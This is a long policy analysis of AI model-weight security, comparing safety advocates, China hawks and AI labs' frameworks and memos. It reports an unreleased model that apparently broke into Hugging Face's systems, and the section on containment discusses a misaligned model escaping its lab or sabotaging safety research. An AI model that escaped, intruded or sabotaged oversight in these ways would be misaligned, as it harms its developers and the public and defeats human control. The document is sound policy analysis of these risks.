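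It would also be hard for one country to trust another's security. The guards would have to stop insiders too, and a government that wanted to cheat could tell its own guards to ignore them. The other country would therefore need to verify the security itself, which means its inspectors would have to be allowed near some of the most sensitive machines in the country they were inspecting. Publishing a comparable model would defeat the arrangement as thoroughly as a theft. Astral Codex Ten notes that open-weight AI is outside central control by design, which makes it a natural worry for people who want to be able to pause AI development.

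Strong weight security might also remove the need for an international agreement. Scher and Thiergart suggest that if the United States kept its lead through chip export controls and very strong security, its government could control frontier AI through domestic regulation alone, at least for a while. China hawks might prefer this to a treaty.

Some people in AI safety doubt that theft makes agreements harder. In another forum debate, one participant argued that races get worse when a government fears that its rival has a decisive model and can't check, so it might be best if the major powers could all get at each other's models. The participant compared this to nuclear weapons, where knowing how many warheads the other side has can calm a race. A critic replied that stealing a model, unlike counting warheads, gives a rival the model itself, which can then help to build the next one. Limited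 access through an interface might reassure a rival without giving it the weights, but the rival would have to trust that it was seeing the strongest model. The critic's reply seems right to me only if the stolen model speeds up research a great deal, because otherwise the thief mostly gains information.

### Keeping a misaligned model in

Many barriers against spies would also hinder a misaligned model that tried to copy itself out of the lab, so safety advocates see a benefit in them even if no foreign government wants the weights. Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked research on how an AI might attack the systems it runs on among the five most cost-effective priorities in AI security.

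Thiergart thinks no system can contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely, though strong containment "can buy time for us to find better solutions". Containment also addresses only escape. A misaligned model could do great harm from inside the lab by giving bad advice or sabotaging safety research that its owners trust it to do.

### Whether the problem is tractable

Ladish called weight security "one of the most tractable problems in the AI safety space". Aligning a superintelligent AI may take new scientific ideas, but he argued that protecting a file requires no new fundamental science. People already know how to write secure code and build secure hardware, he said, and need to apply that knowledge to a very complicated set of systems.

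RAND's judgement that SL5 was not possible in 2024 is closer to Ladish's view than it sounds, because RAND was assessing how much work remained and Ladish was describing what kind of work it was. He accepted that reaching SL5 would take new research and development, and cited RAND's suggestion that some of it could take as long as five years. One of his examples was the tamper-resistant module for weights that RAND proposed. Modern phones already have separate security chips that protect their secrets even when an attacker controls the rest of the phone, so he had some reason to think that engineers could build an equivalent for data centres.

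Security that is tractable in that sense may still be unlikely to arrive in time. Ladish guessed that SL5 might cost about a third of an AI company's budget, though he didn't claim the figure was well calibrated. He thought a company that paid this would fall behind those that didn't, and concluded that companies would not reach SL5 without the government. States also have the best attackers, and he saw no way to find out whether a defence would hold against a state without having those attackers test it. Hired security testers can't legally plant spies or threaten a supplier's staff.

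Later assessments are more pessimistic about timing. In February 2024 Ladish put most labs between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025 Thiergart thought most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that the push for SL5 needed to succeed within one to two years but was starting about three years late. She said basic questions remained open, including whether a company could serve customers at SL5. Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years the company would reach the capabilities its old policy would have required it to protect from state-backed theft. He saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing development or something equally drastic. Those who expect powerful AI in the 2030s can reasonably share Ladish's optimism, but on Karnofsky's timeline, already having the science helps little.

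### Doubts among safety advocates

The most basic doubt about securing weights is that it might make a race to AGI more attractive. The forum post *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that if a loser can steal the winner's weights, winning brings only a brief advantage and losing is bearable. If the weights are secure, the winner stays ahead, so each state has more reason to try to win. The post does not conclude that security is harmful overall, only that it is "not a totally safe win with no plausible downsides". *Peter Jordan's Quick takes* also questions the consensus in favour of securing labs, starting from an imaginary world in which anyone can easily steal any model. Companies in that world would have much less reason to pay for training one.

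The usual reply is that weak security hasn't deterred anyone so far. Developers went on training larger models during the years when Ladish and Thiergart thought a determined state could take them. A participant in the forum debate on verification described a scenario in which a company with weak security builds, for commercial reasons, a model that greatly speeds up AI research. China steals it at once, the US government then locks down the lab, and the two countries race from nearly the same position. On this view the government will secure the labs sooner or later, and the worst time to do it is just after the theft. The reply is convincing about companies but less so about governments, which might well put less money into a race if they expected to be able to steal the result.

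Another doubt is that security against theft protects a model's owner, who may be the source of the danger. In *Buck's Shortform*, Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, separates misuse by outsiders from misuse by people inside an AI company. Keeping thieves out helps with outsiders, but preventing misuse from within requires controls on the company's own staff and changes to how they work. Shlegeris complains that many people recommend measures against outsiders in language that suggests they solve both problems. Preventing theft also doesn't make a misaligned model safe if the company that trained it runs it on the world's largest computing clusters. For that reason, some safety advocates consider stolen weights a secondary risk. Others answer that a thief with few chips could still do enormous damage, because someone who wants help with a weapon may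 need the model only once.

Karnofsky, once a leading voice for weight security, has a more practical doubt. As late as March 2025, 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025) featured him on why information security could decide humanity's future. A year later he still called weight security extremely important, but no longer thought it obviously the best part of security to work on. Protecting weights from the strongest attackers was harder than he had realized, and he worried that Anthropic's focus on it, especially on limiting outgoing data, had drawn effort away from many small, dull improvements that would help against a wider range of threats. Ladish's reply, in effect, is that good ordinary security won't stop a state, and he fears theft by states most. The two disagree mainly about whether a company can do anything about that danger soon.

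Ladish worries that his own remedy could give officials exclusive control of one of the most powerful technologies ever built if SL5 requires a partnership with the government. He doesn't trust them with that control unless someone can hold them to account.

### What to guard first

Safety advocates generally put the weights of dangerous models first, because a thief can use them at once. They have little reason to guard an old model that others have surpassed. Algorithmic insights come next, though Thiergart noted in 2025 that people had discussed their theft less than the theft of weights. Under one proposal from a forum debate, companies would secure weights against theft by states by the time AI makes AI research ten times faster. Soon afterwards, they would give insights the same protection and guard against unauthorised use inside the company.

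Safety research is a harder case because a method for detecting deception in a model reduces risk most when every developer uses it, including a rival that has stolen weights. Secrecy also slows the research. According to *Implications of the AI security gap*, another forum post, strict security would limit outgoing data and so restrict researchers' experiments, especially in interpretability. They would also have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with, see fewer results from other teams, and get little or no help from the newest models.

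Some safety research also makes models more capable. Learning from human feedback, for example, grew partly out of alignment work and became one of the techniques that made chatbots commercially useful. A lab can't always tell in advance which of its safety results will improve capabilities, so safety advocates who agree on securing weights still disagree about what to publish. Part of that disagreement is about how outsiders can check a company that keeps more secrets.

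## Why China hawks want weights secured

China hawks care above all about who ends up with a model. They see American AI as a national asset in a contest with China, so they consider a theft a loss even if the stolen copy never misbehaves or reaches criminals. They made this case at several congressional hearings in 2026. The best-known statement of it is a 2024 essay by a former OpenAI employee who was also worried about misaligned AI.

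### What a theft would hand over

Yusuf Mahmood directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump. On April 16, 2026, he testified to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party that stolen weights would reproduce a frontier model's full capabilities "without any of the costs of training" (*China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*). His policy brief from the same day, *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, cites an estimate that a single large training run cost up to $400 million in 2024.

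David Feith of the Hudson Institute, another think tank, put the stakes higher when he testified to the House Intelligence Committee in September. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, he counted the returns on hundreds of billions of dollars of American investment as at risk. That claim is looser, because much of the money buys chips and buildings, which someone stealing weights would not take.

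A theft would also get around export controls. The United States restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, partly to stop Chinese companies from training models on the American scale. According to Feith, the best American AI chips are roughly five times as powerful as China's best, and Huawei may produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced computing capacity this year as the United States. Mahmood cited an estimate that all Chinese organisations combined own about a fifth as much AI computing power as Google. Whoever steals finished weights skips the training run, where the shortage of chips hurts most. A 2025 opinion article on the national security website The Cipher Brief, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, adds that the thief could distil the stolen model into smaller ones that need fewer chips to run.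 The controls would still limit how many copies the thief could run and how fast it could train a successor.

Hawks expect the Chinese state to use a stolen model for military work, surveillance and hacking. Feith opened his testimony with an imagined crisis over Taiwan, in which China's army uses a model stolen from an American lab to find weak points in US military networks and knocks Pacific forces offline. In July, members of Congress from both parties played a closed-door war game about China obtaining AI at the level of Anthropic's Mythos, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's announcement, *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026). Both scenarios are hypothetical, but AI systems were already finding thousands of software flaws, which supports the assumption about hacking.

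### The espionage record

Hawks think China is likely to steal model weights because it has taken American technology for decades. Andrew Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, traced that record back more than twenty years in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, April 30, 2026). His examples include the Titan Rain attacks on the US government and defence contractors, and Operation Aurora, which took intellectual property from American technology companies in 2009. He recalled that when Presidents Obama and Xi met in 2015, there was hope that China might give up hacking for commercial gain, and said he hears less of that hope now.

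Mahmood added the case of Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer who from about 2013 to 2018 recruited insiders at American and French aviation companies to copy engine designs. An American jury convicted him in 2021. The leading AI case is that of Linwei Ding, the Google engineer convicted in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said at the April hearing that Chinese actors "buy what they can, and steal what they cannot", as Quaggin reported in *China willing to buy or steal US tech to get ahead*.

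There is less evidence that weights themselves have been stolen. Mahmood told Congress that insiders believe states regularly steal frontier weights. His source is *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), for which the consultancy Gladstone AI interviewed more than 100 specialists, including researchers and executives at leading labs. Such people are well placed to know how poor the defences are, but their belief doesn't establish that a theft took place. RAND's interviewees said that most top-level state attacks stay secret, so the lack of a confirmed case proves little about whether weights have been stolen.

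### "Lock Down the Labs"

Leopold Aschenbrenner published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, after OpenAI fired him. One chapter, "Lock Down the Labs", combined the hawks' reasons for security with those of safety advocates. Mahmood cited the series to Congress as an example of the foresight the government needs.

The argument starts from Aschenbrenner's forecast that AGI might arrive by about 2027 and that the superintelligence to follow would decide any military contest. To show how a state might steal such a model, he listed things states have already done, such as breaking into a nuclear weapons programme with no outside network connection.

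He then argued that weights and algorithmic secrets had to be secured by different deadlines. Weights would matter most once models became very powerful, and he thought stealing GPT-4 without the methods used to build it would do little for China. But work on protecting weights had to begin at once, because secure hardware and data centres take years to build. Algorithmic secrets already needed full protection, because labs were then developing the methods he expected to lead to AGI.

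Aschenbrenner measured the value of those secrets in computing power. He estimated that better algorithms multiply the effect of computing power by about three each year, which is close to the finding in RAND's later study that the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months. At that rate, two years of progress is equivalent to a cluster ten times larger, and four years to one a hundred times larger. He estimated that chip controls raised costs for Chinese labs perhaps threefold, so one year of leaked progress would cancel out the controls. This comparison assumes that American labs keep most of their progress to themselves. He argued that they increasingly would, because the leading labs had stopped publishing their advances.

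Aschenbrenner worried most that China would steal a model capable of AI research just as such models were about to improve themselves rapidly, then use it to develop its successors. The United States would lose its lead, and both countries would rush through the most dangerous stage of AI development. Hawks fear this because China would have caught up, and safety advocates fear it because nobody would have time left for safety. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to two years would leave a reasonable margin, enough to spend an extra six months on alignment, for example, but that a lead of one to two months would leave none.

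Aschenbrenner concluded that only the government could provide enough security. An expert told him that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still take the weights if that were its top priority, and that reducing the odds to single-digit percentages would more or less require a government project. Aschenbrenner's list of measures includes isolated data centres with the physical security of military bases, sealed rooms for all research staff, security clearances, constant monitoring and test attacks by the NSA.

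He answered the objection that all this would slow American labs down by arguing that progress at 90 percent of full speed, kept secret, beats progress that China copies at once. The comparison is lopsided because it assumes perfect secrecy in one case and total theft in the other. He also argued, more convincingly, that the government will demand a crackdown sooner or later, and that labs will lose less time if they tighten security step by step than if they have to do it all in a crisis.

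Aschenbrenner also drew on the history of the atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite could serve in a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly, and without Fermi's result to correct them, they turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner argues that this mistake doomed their project. Feith draws a different lesson from the same history, that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only until Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, which was a government project with military guards. So the precedent supports keeping research results secret more clearly than it supports trusting government security.

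### What critics have answered

Aschenbrenner expected open models to fall far behind the best closed ones, but they have not. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), a forum post written with substantial AI help, put DeepSeek's and Alibaba's best models three to six months behind the frontier in June 2026. It argued that if anyone can soon download something nearly as good, a lockdown "buys time, not denial". A commenter replied that the open models were still well behind and that investors clearly believed the leading companies had an advantage worth paying for. The post's argument mainly weakens Aschenbrenner's assumption that good security would produce a lead of years. It does less damage to his safety argument for security than it seems to, because that argument only required extra time.

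There is also little visible evidence of the Chinese campaign Aschenbrenner predicted. A commenter on *How did Leo do?* (2026), Jamie Harris's evaluation of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that China had not hacked any lab for its weights or secrets, perhaps because distillation was cheaper. Another commenter saw little sign of a Chinese push for scale but doubted that evidence of espionage would have surfaced yet. Aschenbrenner had written that China's leaders probably did not yet grasp what AGI would mean, so two years without a visible campaign fit his account as well as his critics', which makes this prediction hard to test.

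Other replies question the remedy. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that the state need not lock down general-purpose models, because they are of limited use without the context of its secret applications, and it already guards that context well. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that describing AI as a matter of national survival is itself dangerous, and that Aschenbrenner never properly considered a pause. The first argument seems weakest for hacking, because a general model can find flaws in ordinary software without any secret context.

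### What Congress heard in 2026

Lohn was more measured, telling the commission that China's motives for stealing models had been limited until recently but were growing because the best models had begun to offer a tactical advantage in cybersecurity. Anthropic's Mythos was not then open to the public, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. AI companies also hold long lists of unfixed software flaws, which a spy might want as much as the model.

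Lohn warned against assuming that China wants what American companies want. American companies race to build the most capable system, while Chinese companies compete for wide adoption by offering free models that are good enough for many uses. Chinese censors block American AI services, and as of April 2026 Chinese companies had bought none of the advanced chips that Washington had recently allowed them to buy. China's leaders may also distrust a foreign model that could contain hidden triggers. These are reasons to doubt that China would build its economy on stolen weights, though they hardly apply to a hacking unit that wants a tool for a few months.

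On July 21 the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on threats to the United States 25 years after the September 11 attacks. According to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, told members that China's spy service would now be looking at frontier AI companies. H.R. McMaster, a first-term Trump national security adviser, said that the long focus on terrorism had drawn resources away from catching Chinese spies. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, agreed that private companies were now targets but criticized the Trump administration for easing chip exports.

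Members of both parties at the hearing agreed that the government should help the labs, but the examples in Defense One's report were distillation and stolen data on military aircraft, not a break-in at an AI company. In his opening statement, published as *Chairman Crawford, Rep. Stefanik Open Full Committee Hearing* (2026), House Intelligence Committee chairman Rick Crawford asked for stronger partnerships with private companies and said the United States must not copy the surveillance systems of authoritarian states.

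### Mandates or help

Hawks agree that a company can't fend off a determined state alone, but they disagree about whether the government should compel companies to improve their security. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, an article for the website War on the Rocks, Jason Ross Arnold (2025) calls for rules that grow stricter with the danger of the model. The least risky models would stay unregulated. Intermediate ones would face mandatory safety evaluations, and the state would enforce secrecy for their weights and new algorithms. For the riskiest, the government would audit data centres, vet and clear staff, and treat both the models and the methods behind them as state secrets. Arnold's support for this much government secrecy is notable because he is a political scientist who has written about the harms of too much of it.

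Mahmood's proposal is narrower. The Pentagon would set minimum security standards for every large American developer, whether or not it sells to the military, but test attacks by the NSA would be voluntary. Lohn also favours mandatory standards, but only for companies that can afford them. He suggests that the cybersecurity agency CISA could issue them, as other officials have done for pipelines and railways.

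The Cipher Brief article proposes classified threat briefings, voluntary guidelines and a lead agency to support the industry. David Shedd, a former acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told a House hearing that the country should protect its technology better without overregulating private industry, Telangana Today reported. Feith takes a position between the two sides. Under his "security compact", the government would supply intelligence and help with vetting, and labs "should meet serious standards", but he doesn't say what would happen to a lab that refused.

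Which side of the dispute is right depends on why labs are insecure. Briefings and guidelines can fix a lack of knowledge about attackers, but they do less if the problem is weak incentives, as Mahmood's brief argues. That argument seems right for expensive measures, because without a mandate a company could pay for them while its rivals did not. But a mandate has to require something companies can do. RAND judged in 2024 that its highest security level, SL5, was out of reach, so a law that demanded it immediately would in effect halt frontier development, the outcome hawks least want. This favours basic rules now and government money for the rest. Arnold takes a similar view, calling security spending a strategic co-investment.

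### How much depends on China

Much of the hawks' case depends on the thief being China. If one American company stole another's model, the owner would lose its investment, but the United States would not lose ground to a rival. The export-control argument applies only to a thief that the controls restrict but that still has enough chips to build on the stolen model. Aschenbrenner's scenario of a stolen automated AI researcher also requires a thief with many chips, because its research would use a great deal of computing power. Among America's adversaries, only China has a large AI industry that could use such a model.

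The military argument also applies to thieves other than China. A model that finds software flaws would be useful to Russia, Iran or North Korea, and Aschenbrenner warned about all three. He also warned that terrorists could bypass a stolen model's safety measures. Any thief could do this, and safety advocates make the same point.

How much security a lab needs also depends on the adversary. Google DeepMind's 2024 safety framework, as Aschenbrenner read it, reserved its second-highest security level for attackers like North Korea and its highest for priority operations by the most capable states. DeepMind placed itself at level zero. A hawk who feared only the smaller states could accept the second-highest level, so the case for the most burdensome measures depends largely on the assumption that China will make a lab's weights one of its chief targets.

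### What hawks would guard first

Many hawks think the most valuable asset lies outside the labs. Feith said that computing power might be the most important technology advantage the United States can control, and an April 2026 report by the House Select Committee on China emphasizes chips and the machines that make them. Even at the hearing on Chinese theft of American AI, witnesses dwelt on "more obvious problems" than stolen models, according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *In Hearing, Congress Says China Stealing American AI Models*.

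Whether hawks worry more about the theft of weights or of algorithmic insights depends on when they expect models to become decisive. Aschenbrenner put algorithmic insights first in 2024, when he thought models were still too weak to matter much. Two years later Mahmood called weights "in some respects the more acute" vulnerability, because a thief can deploy them immediately. Both are hard to protect from insiders. Miles Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that people change companies all the time and take secrets with them. Aschenbrenner argues, however, that trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation, and that only dozens of people need to know the key details of any one breakthrough.

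China hawks worry most about the theft of unreleased models. A rival can query or distil a public model without breaking in. An unreleased model may be months ahead, and the company may be using it to speed up its own research. Safeguards matter less to hawks here, because even a stolen model that still refused to help with weapons could write code and assist with AI research.

The Cipher Brief article warns that Chinese hackers who got into a lab could end up knowing more about its secret models than American officials do. It therefore recommends that the government learn about internal models and their capabilities directly from developers, including models a company never intends to release. Companies may like this proposal less than offers of help.

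## How AI developers describe weight security to different audiences

Much of what China hawks and safety advocates know about security at AI labs comes from the labs, which describe it in different documents for different readers. People who want to hold a developer to its safety commitments read its safety framework, while Congress and the White House get memos, letters and policy submissions. In the frameworks, the companies describe theft of model weights as a possible route to catastrophe, whoever the thief is, but in the documents for Washington they write mostly about China.

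### What the safety frameworks promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, bases the attackers a developer should guard against on what its model can do. If a model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known chemical or biological weapon, the developer should be able to keep the model's weights from individuals and small teams. If it could replace the scarce experts needed to design a new weapon, the developer has to guard against well-funded groups. If it could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, the attackers include "top-tier states" and the company's own staff, up to the chief executive.

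The policy names no country. Under it, developers should defend against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime, but developers inside such a regime need not treat each other as threats to their weights. By that rule, a Chinese lab under a credible agreement would not count as a threat, while an American lab that refused to join would, and few hawks would accept either conclusion.

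Anthropic separates what it recommends for the whole industry from what it promises to do itself. For the two more demanding cases, novel weapons and automated research, it recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, but says it can't commit to this unilaterally. It promises to maintain its current safeguards, called ASL-3. If its models reach the automated-research threshold, it also promises to complete "moonshot" research projects on stopping the world's best-resourced attackers, and to use AI to search its development logs for threats, including insiders.

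In May 2025 Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. It reasoned that the weapons danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards, than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. This reasoning holds if the harm is mass misuse, but it doesn't address the hawks' fear that a single spy will copy the weights for a government.

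The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also ties safeguards to capability. OpenAI won't deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and "Critical" capability requires safeguards during development as well. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, security controls are the only response the framework lists for a High capability to improve AI itself. OpenAI's plan for that capability therefore depends on keeping intruders from stealing or misusing the model.

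In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. An upcoming system, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking, and another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Because the intruder was an American lab's own model, the break-in fits much better in a safety framework than in a memo about China.

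Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls the safety and security of frontier models "a global public good". Its April update raised the standard to "Security Level 2+" for models that criminals or others could misuse. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the change, describes this level as RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. But Google may accept a lower level if it matches what other developers apply to similar models. This makes sense for a public good that one company can't supply alone, but it also means Google's security can count as adequate when every developer is badly protected.

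### What the companies tell Washington

In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House, which had asked for ideas on AI policy, that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". It contrasted American-led AI built on democratic principles with the Party's authoritarian AI. It kept that contrast in the title of its February 12, 2026 memo to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". According to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Chinese Rival DeepSeek Distilled US AI Models*, OpenAI accused DeepSeek in the memo of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American labs. Mahmood told Congress that the memo also described signs of distillation by several other Chinese developers and some university labs, as well as attacks from Russia.

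Besides its commercial complaint about free-riding, OpenAI made a safety argument in the memo. It wrote that Chinese models were "actively cutting corners" on safety, according to a Reuters report in The News. It also alleged possible attempts to bypass ChatGPT's safeguards on chemical and biological weapons, according to *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the hawkish think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies.

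Anthropic published its own accusations eleven days later in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic argued that models built by distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, that authoritarian governments could use them for hacking and surveillance, and that the copying undermines chip export controls. It added that observers wrongly took the Chinese labs' rapid progress as proof that the controls don't work.

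In May, OpenAI made a larger request in a letter to the leaders of both parties in Congress. Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, called frontier AI systems "strategic assets" and asked for "strategic compute", a standing supply of chips, data centres and power that the government could use to run them. He compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. He mentioned adversaries and said the computers must be secure, but did not mention the theft of weights.

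Two days after that letter, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for a third audience, regulators. The document explains how the company meets California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice, which expects adequate cybersecurity for the models it covers. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation and included practices beyond what the law requires.

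The table compares each company's framework with its February 2026 statement.

| Document | Who the attacker is | What harm follows | What the company says it will do | What it wants from government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | No list of the attackers it plans to withstand | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI that improves itself | Withhold High-capability models until it has sufficiently reduced the risks | Little; it governs OpenAI's own decisions |
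| OpenAI, memo to the House committee | DeepSeek, other Chinese developers and university labs; some attacks from Russia | Free-riding on American work; less safe models | Enforce its terms while allowing permitted distillation | Joint work on norms and best practices; shared intelligence |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Anyone from small teams to top-tier states, and insiders up to the chief executive; no country named | Catastrophe from weapons, misaligned AI or runaway AI research | Keep ASL-3 safeguards; recommend SL4 for the whole industry without promising it | Third-party oversight of frontier developers, possibly through national regulation |
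| Anthropic, distillation statement | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and the resellers they use | Lost safeguards, military use, a smaller American lead | Detect copying, check accounts, share warnings, make outputs less useful to copiers | A coordinated response with industry; continued chip controls |

### What changes with the reader

The companies warn both audiences that a model outside its developer's control may lose its safeguards. Anthropic also tells both that no company can solve the problem alone, but it draws different conclusions from this. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* concludes that outside bodies should judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough, while the distillation statement concludes that policymakers should join developers against the Chinese labs.

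Anthropic's position on distillation also changed. In October 2024 its security standard for its current models dropped a commitment to resist distillation attacks, which Anthropic explained by saying those models hadn't reached potentially harmful abilities. By February 2026 it was calling for rapid action. Its models had become much more capable by then, so both positions could be sincere. But the distillation campaigns it described targeted reasoning, coding and tool use rather than weapons knowledge, and its argument about America's lead would apply even to a model with no dangerous abilities.

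The biggest difference is in what the companies say is at risk. The frameworks are about weights, while the February statements are about distillation from answers that outsiders obtained through accounts. Companies have a plausible reason to prefer discussing distillation in Washington. A developer that reports it is the victim of customers who broke its rules, and the remedy is action against those customers. Telling Congress that a foreign state could take its weights would invite questions about the developer's own defences, and perhaps a law. No company has given this as its reason, and distillation was also more pressing because it was already happening.

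The February statements also barely mention insiders. Of the four documents, only Anthropic's policy treats a lab's own chief executive as a possible danger. A memo asking the government to help a company would be an odd place to raise that risk, though the government might want to know about it.

### The commercial interest

Both descriptions serve the companies' commercial interests. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* explains that American labs spend billions on computing power for training and try to earn it back through subscriptions and paid access, which works only if competitors can't offer the same abilities. Chinese labs undermine this business model when they extract those abilities and publish the resulting models. Stolen weights would undermine it faster, so even a company unconcerned about catastrophe or China would want to stop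 both distillation and weight theft.

Ordinary law gives the companies little help against distillation. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) described it as a breach of the companies' terms of service, which is a matter of contract. According to the Just Security article, it is unclear whether model outputs count as trade secrets, and criminal charges would be hard to enforce against people in China. A threat to national security gives the government a reason to act that a contract dispute wouldn't.

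The framing also helps companies get assistance without new obligations. OpenAI's memo proposed that officials work with industry on norms and best practices. The White House response in spring 2026 was similar, telling federal agencies to share intelligence with American developers, help them strengthen their defences and look into holding foreign actors accountable. According to The Next Web, it was not a binding regulation and came with no sanctions. Lehane's request for a national reserve of computing power would cost the government far more and the companies nothing. He modelled it on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory that ran OpenAI's o3, so the reserve could also run OpenAI's products.

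Anthropic fits this pattern less well. Its policy says the best arrangement would put all relevant frontier developers under outside oversight, which would bind Anthropic too. It also loses customers by refusing, for national security reasons, to sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Like any developer, it has an interest in limiting copying, but that interest alone doesn't explain these choices.

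Critics have accused the American companies of theft in turn. After the February disclosures, Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI developer, called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale", a reference to the copyrighted material that AI companies collect from the web. Just Security replies that the Chinese labs used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, and that American courts can hold American companies responsible for infringement. It bases its case for government action on keeping these abilities out of China's military, an argument that doesn't require the American companies to be innocent but gives up the claim that they deserve help.

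OpenAI and Google have also taken a softer line on copying. An industry letter in favour of open-weight models, which appears to be the one both companies signed in July 2026, warns policymakers not to confuse legitimate development techniques such as distillation with misappropriation. The developer and blogger Simon Willison called this the letter's one surprising note. The letter and OpenAI's memo can both be right, but a lawmaker who read only the letter would have a very different idea of what needs fixing from one who read only the memo.

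### One threat, two descriptions

The companies respond to the charge of double framing by saying that their documents serve different purposes. Anthropic says it deliberately limits its policy to the most severe risks and handles other obligations in separate documents, and OpenAI says much the same about its regulatory framework. On this view, a Chinese intelligence service is both the strongest attacker in the safety framework and the rival in the memo. China's labs aren't bound by a safety regime that Anthropic would consider credible, so Anthropic's policy already treats the Chinese state as a threat without naming it.

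The reply works well for state theft of weights. Whether the thief is dangerous because it's China or because it's careless, the lab needs the same isolated networks, output limits and staff vetting. Lost safeguards are the first harm mentioned in the distillation statement, so the safety argument isn't hidden from Washington either.

The reply is weaker when the choice of description affects what to do. If China and the United States agreed on safety rules and could verify compliance, Anthropic's policy would justify each side worrying less about theft by the other. Its distillation statement wouldn't, because a Chinese lab that followed every safety rule would still be narrowing America's lead. The two documents would then support opposite approaches to the same lab.

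They can also conflict over secrecy. Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models and may redact trade secrets, though it promises to disclose each redaction. If it judges that its models can automate AI research and that the redactions leave out something important, an outside reviewer must see the withheld parts. In July 2026 it stopped promising unredacted reports to all staff with ordinary clearance and instead promised them to at least 200 employees, because some of the information was too sensitive to share widely. Sharing the full reports with fewer people makes leaks less likely, but it also leaves fewer people inside the company able to object to its conclusions.

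Toner, who was on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023 and now leads a technology and security research centre at Georgetown University, told the senators that "IP concerns must not be used as an excuse not to share information". She said that what the public most needs, such as test results and the developer's reasons for thinking a model is safe, overlaps very little with what a thief would want, such as training methods and the weights. If she is right, security is usually a poor reason for a company to withhold its safety reasoning.

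### How the camps responded

Hawks mostly took up the companies' statements about China. Jack Burnham, in the FDD brief, read OpenAI's memo as evidence of intellectual property theft that feeds China's military, and recommended more staff and steadier funding for NIST. Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, said that theft by distillation partly explained China's rapid progress. Moolenaar, whose committee received the memo, co-sponsored a bill to identify and sanction foreign companies that copy American models, which goes well beyond the best practices OpenAI had suggested.

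Mahmood went furthest in connecting distillation with the theft of weights. After quoting both companies on distillation, he cited Anthropic's security chief, who had spent almost half of the job thinking about "protecting that one file". He used this to argue to Congress that the labs' current protection was probably insufficient. Moolenaar has taken a stricter position. His AI framework, published by the House Select Committee on China, calls weights the most "weaponizable" part of an AI system and would require companies to train all frontier models inside the United States.

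Safety advocates have paid more attention to the promises. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch wanted OpenAI to say which attackers it expected to withstand, let outsiders audit its security and plan for SL5. It cited Anthropic's policy as a better example on the first point. Toner took distillation seriously but warned senators against policies aimed only at it, because they could draw effort away from worse threats such as Chinese use of American models for cyberattacks. She said it was unclear how much distillation had helped Chinese labs, whereas Anthropic had told the public that their progress depended on it "in significant part".

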